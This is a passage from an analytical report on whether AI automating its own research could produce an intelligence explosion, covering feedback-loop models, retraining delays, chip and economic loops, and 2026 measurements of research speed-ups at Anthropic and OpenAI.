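Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a companion research note, estimates the delay by calculating how many times efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. In the simple loop this number is 1/(λ−β), and the note's median estimate is about five. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. This raises the total from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling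 would have been enough, the company needs two. The calculation assumes that a company can spread a smaller training run over the same number of chips, which may not always be possible.

The note also simulates the period after full automation, when research on the same chips would initially double efficiency in about a month. The table gives the number of months until efficiency diverges.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
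|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the simpler calculation. This is because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research, as if full automation had arrived suddenly, while the simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up. If AI takes over research gradually, as in the task model, the smaller delay is more realistic.

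However, the simulation has a single AI system train continuously on half the chips, rather than training each generation from scratch. Each improvement in method makes further training more effective, and the system never has to wait for a run to finish. Efficiency can therefore still diverge, which would be impossible if every generation had to start again and needed some minimum time.

A delay that can't shrink matters much more. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, changed the simple loop so that the AI researchers always run on methods that are τ months old:

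dA/dt = δ · [K · A(t−τ)]^λ · A(t)^(1−β)

They prove that efficiency never diverges for any fixed delay, however short. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates, and in the long run log A is multiplied by r every τ months. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay also matters long before the date of divergence. With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an initial growth rate of 15 per cent a month, efficiency rises a thousandfold in under 16 months without a delay. With a three-month delay, and constant efficiency beforehand, the same rise takes about 33 months. So a delay can double the length of an explosion if companies can't shorten it, although it adds little if they can keep shortening it. The proof assumes that all feedback goes through the delay, so it doesn't apply if some improvements reach the AI researchers immediately.

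Some improvements don't need a long training run. Companies can write better prompts, give a model new tools, improve its scaffolding, or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. They can also fine-tune an existing model by training it briefly on a narrower task. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques of these kinds often improved performance in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute fivefold would have, and occasionally as much as increasing it a hundredfold.

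These gains are large, but they mostly apply to particular kinds of task, and developers could run out of them if the underlying model stays the same. Fine-tuning is also becoming a less certain way to save time, because companies have begun fine-tuning models for longer to develop new capabilities. The research note concludes that if training still takes about three months when a software explosion starts, the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless improvements of this kind are large.

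### How uncertain the date would be

The simple loop treats progress as continuous and gives a single date of divergence. Li and colleagues instead model separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor, and the average wait for the next is proportional to A^−(λ−β), so it gets shorter as efficiency rises. The condition for divergence is still r > 1.

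But the date can vary a great deal. The table uses the same initial growth rate as the previous example and the same values of λ and β, which come from Chan and colleagues. Times are in months. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The last two columns concern an observer trying to detect the acceleration.

| Size of each improvement | Average date of divergence | Range containing 90% of dates | Average time until detection | Average time left after detection |
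|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When progress consists of many small improvements, short and long waits average out, but when there are only a few large ones, a single long wait near the beginning can delay the explosion by a year or more. Large improvements also make an early explosion more likely. The chance of divergence within a year is 14 per cent if each improvement is a doubling, but below 1 per cent if each adds 10 per cent.

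Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Some improvements, such as the Transformer, are large, but most are probably much smaller. This mix of sizes makes the date less predictable than it would be if all improvements were the same size and the average date were unchanged.

A forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the date approaches, even for someone who knows every parameter. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37 per cent of its average. This makes it risky to wait for a clearer forecast. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready has to start while the average wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the example, that wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late.

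The parameters are uncertain too, which mainly adds the possibility of a very long wait. Li and colleagues tried a distribution for r with 90 per cent of its probability between 0.73 and 2.09. Given that r was above 1, the median wait was about 17 months, but there was a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait was infinite, because values of r just above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

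### How soon an observer could recognise acceleration

For the last two columns of the table, Li and colleagues gave the observer an easy task. The observer sees every improvement arrive, knows the initial rate, and has to distinguish between only two possibilities. Either improvements keep arriving at that rate, which means steady exponential growth, or the rate rises by a known factor after each one. The observer decides once, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever possibility is true.

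If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the observer needs to see 130 of them. That takes about six and a half months on average, and ten months remain. If each improvement is a doubling, nine are enough, but by then efficiency has risen about 500-fold and less than two months remain on average. The observer gets an earlier warning when improvements are small, because many waiting times can be seen before most of the explosion has happened.

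A real observer has a harder task, because companies publish models and benchmark scores, not the date of every improvement, and nobody knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest that an observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. But their observer uses only the arrival times, and evidence from inside a company, such as how much of the research AI has taken over, could give an earlier warning.

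Evidence that growth is accelerating does not show that it is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. In an example from Ord, an AI system's measured intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. A researcher who assumes a power law would conclude that this growth is singular. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and remains finite at every date.

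Another equation could match those three months and diverge later, because whether growth is singular depends on how the loop behaves at AI levels nobody has observed. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for singular growth. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. If the reports showed generation times levelling off at several weeks, near-term growth could be extremely fast but would probably not follow a singular path. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

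## Loops through chips, the economy and wider abilities

A software explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips, but the real stock is growing quickly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022.

More chips help even if AI doesn't help make them. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, efficiency growth in the simple loop slows toward zero if the stock of chips is fixed. If the stock instead grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually doubles λ/(β−λ) = 4 times for each doubling of chips. If chips doubled every two years, efficiency would then quadruple every year.

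If AI also speeds up growth in the supply of chips, that growth becomes part of the feedback. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two such loops from the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the paper's rough probability that the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI does all the work in it.

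| Loop | Main delay | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print a large stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% |

Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but a better chip makes little difference until many have been made. At the recent pace, new chips take about seven months to add as much computing power as all existing chips provide.

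The slower loops would probably also start later. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect the data they need to automate it. Chip researchers often pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas physically. Automating chip production would also require capable robots.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Chip research has historically had returns of about 5, far above the 1 needed for acceleration. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. With all three loops running, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the probability of acceleration at 90 per cent, though all these figures leave out regulation and conflict. They find it fairly plausible that a software explosion would raise effective compute about a thousandfold and then slow down,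 and that the chip loops would take over only later.

In another loop, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within one company or across a whole economy. A single company can buy chips as soon as it has the money, but the industry can't buy more chips than the factories make. At a large scale, the chip production loop therefore limits the economic loop.

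### When neither sector would accelerate alone

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model how research in one sector helps research in others. Better software lets chip companies run more AI researchers, and better chips let software companies do the same. Two such feedback loops can together make progress accelerate even when each is too weak to do so alone.

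Suppose A is algorithmic efficiency and H is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending on chips is constant, so K rises in proportion to H. AI does all the software research, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 as before. It does only 10 per cent of the chip research, and a fixed number of people do the rest. Chip research also has a λ of 0.4, but its returns are 5, so its difficulty parameter is 0.08. If AI labour and human labour combine in Cobb–Douglas form, an increase of 1 per cent in A or H has these effects:

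| | 1% more A | 1% more H |
|---|---|---|
| New software efficiency found per month | +0.90% | +0.40% |
| New chip efficiency found per month | +0.04% | +0.96% |

These four numbers make up the feedback matrix. The 0.90 and the 0.96 measure how strongly each sector feeds back on itself. Both are below 1, so neither sector would accelerate alone.

If A rises by 2.5 per cent and H by 1 per cent at the same time, new software efficiency per month rises by 0.90 × 2.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.65 per cent, and new chip efficiency by 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.06 per cent. Each increase is 1.06 times the initial gain in the same sector. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the largest number by which the matrix can multiply every part of some mix of gains. Because it exceeds 1, new discoveries grow faster than the stock of existing ones, and growth accelerates. With only one sector, the matrix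 is a single number, 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates under the familiar condition λ > β.

The test is simpler for two sectors that would each fall short alone. Growth accelerates if the product of the cross-effects (0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016) is larger than the product of the shortfalls from 1 (0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004). In this example, AI would have to do only 4 per cent of chip research for growth to accelerate with the two sectors together, compared with 20 per cent for chip research alone.

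The acceleration is slow at first. If efficiency starts by tripling every year and chips improve by 42 per cent a year, the pace of progress takes about 17 years to double. It doubles again in another eight years, and the equations diverge after 33 years. The equations leave out the time it takes to make chips, which would add to the delay.

### The calibration for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues apply the same condition to an economy that also produces ordinary goods and invests part of its output in computing power. The result depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13 per cent. Automating a task in chip research contributes several times as much as automating one in the production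 of final goods.

The effect of automation is small at first and then compounds. Automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive. Davidson and colleagues note that output could still take many decades to diverge if automation is just above this threshold. Their fastest illustration, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, reaches a singularity within six years.

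The 13 per cent threshold is low partly because the calibration uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. With stronger bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough. The threshold also covers tasks in every sector, including physical work, so AI writing most of the code at a few companies does not meet it.

There is little direct evidence on how strong the economic loop is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending. Investment based on expectations can speed up the loop, because the money arrives before the sales, but this funding can also stop if investors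 lose confidence. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30 per cent a year. They report that AI-driven growth in the GATE model takes off more easily than expected and supports much larger investment.

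However, the economic loop can help sustain acceleration even if it is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, and the total must exceed 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, which is roughly what their figures for recent years imply, the strength of the economic loop only has to exceed 0.4.

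### Narrow and broad abilities

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow part, which contributes to algorithm research, and a broad part, which contributes to economic output. Only the narrow part feeds back into algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency can accelerate while broad capability does not.

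For example, suppose efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, so that it becomes infinite after two years. Suppose also that each doubling raises broad capability by half as much as the one before, by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, perhaps because the data needed for other kinds of work are scarce. Broad capability then grows at a steady rate of about 10 per cent a year and is only about 21 per cent higher after the two years.

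In the equations, broad capability accelerates if two terms add up to more than 1. The first is the total elasticity of efficiency growth, and the second is how the benefit to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. In the example, the elasticity is 2, but the benefit halves with each doubling of efficiency, so the second term is −1. The sum is exactly 1, so broad capability grows steadily.

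The loops through chips and the economy would also be weaker if AI progress accelerated only in a narrow set of abilities. Running a chip factory or raising output across the economy takes broad abilities, although a company can earn a good deal from coding tools alone.

The software loop may stall if AI can improve only one of the two processes needed to build a model. As that process needs less computing power, the other accounts for more of the total, and further improvements matter less. If the process AI can improve initially takes 99 per cent of the computing power, instead of half as in the earlier example, overall efficiency could rise as much as 100-fold.

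With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Cunningham and colleagues' condition implies that overall efficiency accelerates only while the improvable process uses more than about 94 per cent of the computing power. The process's share falls below that level once it has become 6.6 times as efficient. Overall efficiency is then about six times its starting level and growing 11 per cent faster than at the start. By the time the process has improved a thousandfold, overall efficiency has risen 91-fold, but its growth rate has fallen to about 4 per cent of its starting value. Overall efficiency can accelerate again only if AI learns to improve the other process.

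### Whether success in mathematics carries over

AI's results in mathematics have made the question of how far narrow progress spreads more pressing. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

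The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about what such results imply. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was sceptical of training AI on tasks with checkable outcomes, because companies were building in skills one at a time, such as how to use a web browser. He argued that this approach would be doomed if AI were close to learning as people do. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

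Patel mainly argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can matter more to them than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and deep learning has advanced without much new theory. Patel gives the example of the Transformer. People had worked on attention, its central mechanism, for several years before the 2017 paper, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the architecture two years earlier. A system that persistently combined known ideas might have found it sooner.

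Ord is more doubtful about what success at proofs shows. Patel cites Ord's view that AI systems are beginning to automate proofs but have hardly shown that they can pose deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Before the results of autumn 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt raised a similar doubt in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, asking whether research really accelerates if AI makes it easier to find a lemma but not to have a good idea.

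Patel's reply is strong against the claim that solving hard problems requires asking deep questions, but weaker on how hard it is to check answers. A proof checker can establish definitively whether a proof of any difficulty is correct, whereas a training experiment gives a noisy result that may not hold in a larger model. AI systems could therefore make rapid progress on improvements that show up in small experiments and much slower progress on new architectures, which is the pattern that produces a growth spurt. The Transformer fits Patel's argument, but it also fits this worry, because its advantage over the older design was far smaller in small training runs.

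The step from AI research to every other field is harder to defend. Patel discussed two of the obstacles with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. It can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, and many real-world tasks don't fit into the environments that companies use for training. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence is coming, but Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that he listed pipelines, experiments and know-how in particular fields as remaining gaps.

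Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles, and perhaps new materials, alongside slow progress in messier fields. But narrow progress could quickly become broad, they write, if an AI system optimizing only for research benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. The scarcity of data in other fields would then matter much less.

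## Measured research speed-ups inside AI companies

AI systems have been doing a growing share of AI research since 2025, so people can now try to measure the speed-up so far, in two ways. The labour speed-up is how much faster researchers work because of AI. The overall speed-up is how much faster AI improves as a result. It is normally smaller than the labour speed-up, because progress also depends on computing power.

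### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate of an overall speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time workers. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

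METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval of the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 |
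| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

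METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

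The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two.

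### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for the same reason that OpenAI's did a year earlier. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The index scores of its best models then began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the scores of Anthropic's models did not make a similar change, also a rough doubling in growth, until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may also have come from reinforcement learning.

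This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR thinks that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. It is less convincing for why progress was still fast a year later, since METR saw internal evidence on that point. More data would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's growth was roughly steady at its new rate after the change in 2024, but if Anthropic's growth rate keeps rising as its models improve, reinforcement learning alone becomes a less likely cause.

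Some of the acceleration could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest a jump with Claude Mythos, which is larger than its predecessors, and no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

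A third possibility is that researchers had more computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 multiplied by research compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the logarithmic gain. If the two together caused METR's 80 per cent, AI labour would account for about 44 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

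Any acceleration that came from extra computing power could not continue in a software explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, even if one credits AI with that computing power because AI made it worth having. METR's finding about training compute does not show whether companies expanded their experiments, because they can do so without making their final training runs grow any faster.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

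Pretraining loss, which does not depend on benchmarks, measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale, since the loss is log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that companies should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step.

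*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because the old rate is a poor baseline. OpenAI was making most of its progress in other ways. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Gains in that period came mainly from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against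 a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs and then applied the methods it had accumulated, loss would fall steeply even if people had done all the research. This fits the date of the break well, and anyone who attributes the break to AI needs evidence against the catch-up explanation.

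There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, which is that loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, while most useful tasks require long outputs, and some models use long outputs better than others. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement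 learning.

The main difficulty for models of the feedback loop is that a larger training run lowers the loss even if algorithmic efficiency stays the same. To calculate algorithmic efficiency (A) from the record of losses, researchers would need to know how much computing power OpenAI used to train each model.

### From an overall speed-up to a labour speed-up

If AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have much more than doubled the speed of the researchers' work. Cotra estimates this labour speed-up in three steps.

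The first step allows for training compute. Effective compute is T · A, so its growth rate is g_T + g_A. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, a doubling of the total has to come entirely from efficiency:

new g_A / old g_A = 2 + g_T / g_A

By Epoch AI's figures, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold. At those rates, software progress must become 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts the required speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

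The second step accounts for experiments by assuming a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute are similarly important. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so Cotra's speed-up of 2 to 3 times in software progress requires a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of fast progress, the speed-up needed would be about tenfold. She stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

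The assumption about experiments affects the result the most. With 2.5 as the middle of the range for software progress, squaring gives 6.25, and the third step multiplies that by 1.6 to reach ten. Without the square, the result would be only 4, while leaving out either of the other steps would still give more than 6.

This assumption is also among those with the least evidence. The table shows the labour speed-up needed to make software progress 2.5 times as fast if experiment compute stays on its old trend and progress is proportional to research effort. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

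| How labour and experiments combine | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 2.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas, weight of 0.45 on experiments | 5.3 |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 6.3 |
| σ = 0.71, equal weights | 11 |
| Cobb–Douglas, weight of two-thirds on experiments | 16 |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | impossible |

The last row is impossible because labour alone could never raise research effort more than twofold. Davidson (2026) makes a similar point in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, but not the more plausible view that a shortage of experiments will slow research somewhat later. Even ruling out the strongest claims requires that labour caused the speed-up. If research compute grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suggests, strong bottlenecks are still possible.

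The third step matters more the longer the fast progress lasts. In the research production equation with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 1.1 a year, the required labour speed-up rises from 6.25 to ten in about three and a half months, and would be over thirty after a full year. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore fits best if AI became the main cause of the acceleration only recently, as METR believes.

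A tenfold labour speed-up in this sense means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would repeat some of one another's work. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

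The same reasoning implies that future acceleration will be harder. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, the next tenfold increase will not speed it up much either. Someone who believes that experiments matter a lot should infer a larger labour speed-up from METR's finding, but expect less from each further improvement in AI researchers.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure from earlier in the year. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain at the time was somewhat lower.

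People may mean different things by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour speed-up as AI help worth as much as having all technical staff do everything four times as fast, and considers a speed-up of that size very unlikely. An engineer can produce four times as much code and still spend as long as before in meetings or waiting for experiments. Even a true fourfold speed-up would imply only about 1.6 times the overall progress if we apply Cotra's first two steps in reverse, using Epoch AI's growth rates.

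METR has warned against relying on surveys of this kind. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026) concluded that a survey on how staff used Claude provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is therefore weak support for either.

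Surveys elsewhere have produced lower estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The gap could be real, because Anthropic's staff have better models and more computing power to run them.

Records of finished work don't rely on memory, but they measure only part of research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that the eightfold rise still implies more than a twofold labour speed-up under standard economic assumptions. For example, if research output followed a Cobb–Douglas function in which coding had a one-third share, eight times as much code would double output, because 8^(1/3) =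 2.

Anthropic's other measures show rapid improvement on tasks with a clear goal. In one test, a model is asked to make the training code for a small AI system run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model released five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the comparison shows that models are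 getting better, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues used one of these self-reports to estimate the strength of the loop. By their figures, the loop sustains itself only if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

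The fourfold gain that staff reported, spread over 16 points, comes to only about 9 per cent a point. With returns to research of 1 and an elasticity of capability to efficiency of 6.5, the strength of the loop is:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

The loop would therefore have been about 60 per cent as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this estimate is probably too high, partly because research output rises by less than staff productivity. If labour and experiments have equal weights, a fourfold labour speed-up only doubles research effort. The gain per point is then about 4 per cent, and the product falls to about 0.3.

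METR's assessment came out less than two months later. With Cotra's tenfold labour speed-up and the same 16 points, the gain is about 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold. But this again treats labour as the whole of research effort. With equal weights, a tenfold labour speed-up raises effort 3.2-fold, or about 7 per cent a point, and the product is just under 0.5. Anthropic's internal models in October 2026 were probably also more than 16 points above the starting model, which would lower the product further. On these figures, the loop has become much stronger but is still too weak to sustain itself.

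Davidson reaches a similar view by looking at each stage of the loop. He now thinks that gains in capability increase research labour much more than he had believed. His estimate of how much the extra labour increases total research effort has changed only slightly. The last stage, from effort to capability, also looks somewhat stronger to him, because new methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has reason to raise their estimate of this last stage more, since the acceleration would then need another cause. Overall, he now thinks early automation of AI research is much more likely than he did before, but an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately more likely.

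Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, made the case against an explosion before METR's assessment appeared. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress but argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would be a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. His other arguments are that:

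- real research is harder than benchmarks, and large gains on benchmarks bring much smaller practical gains;
- progress showed no sign of a runaway acceleration;
- maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

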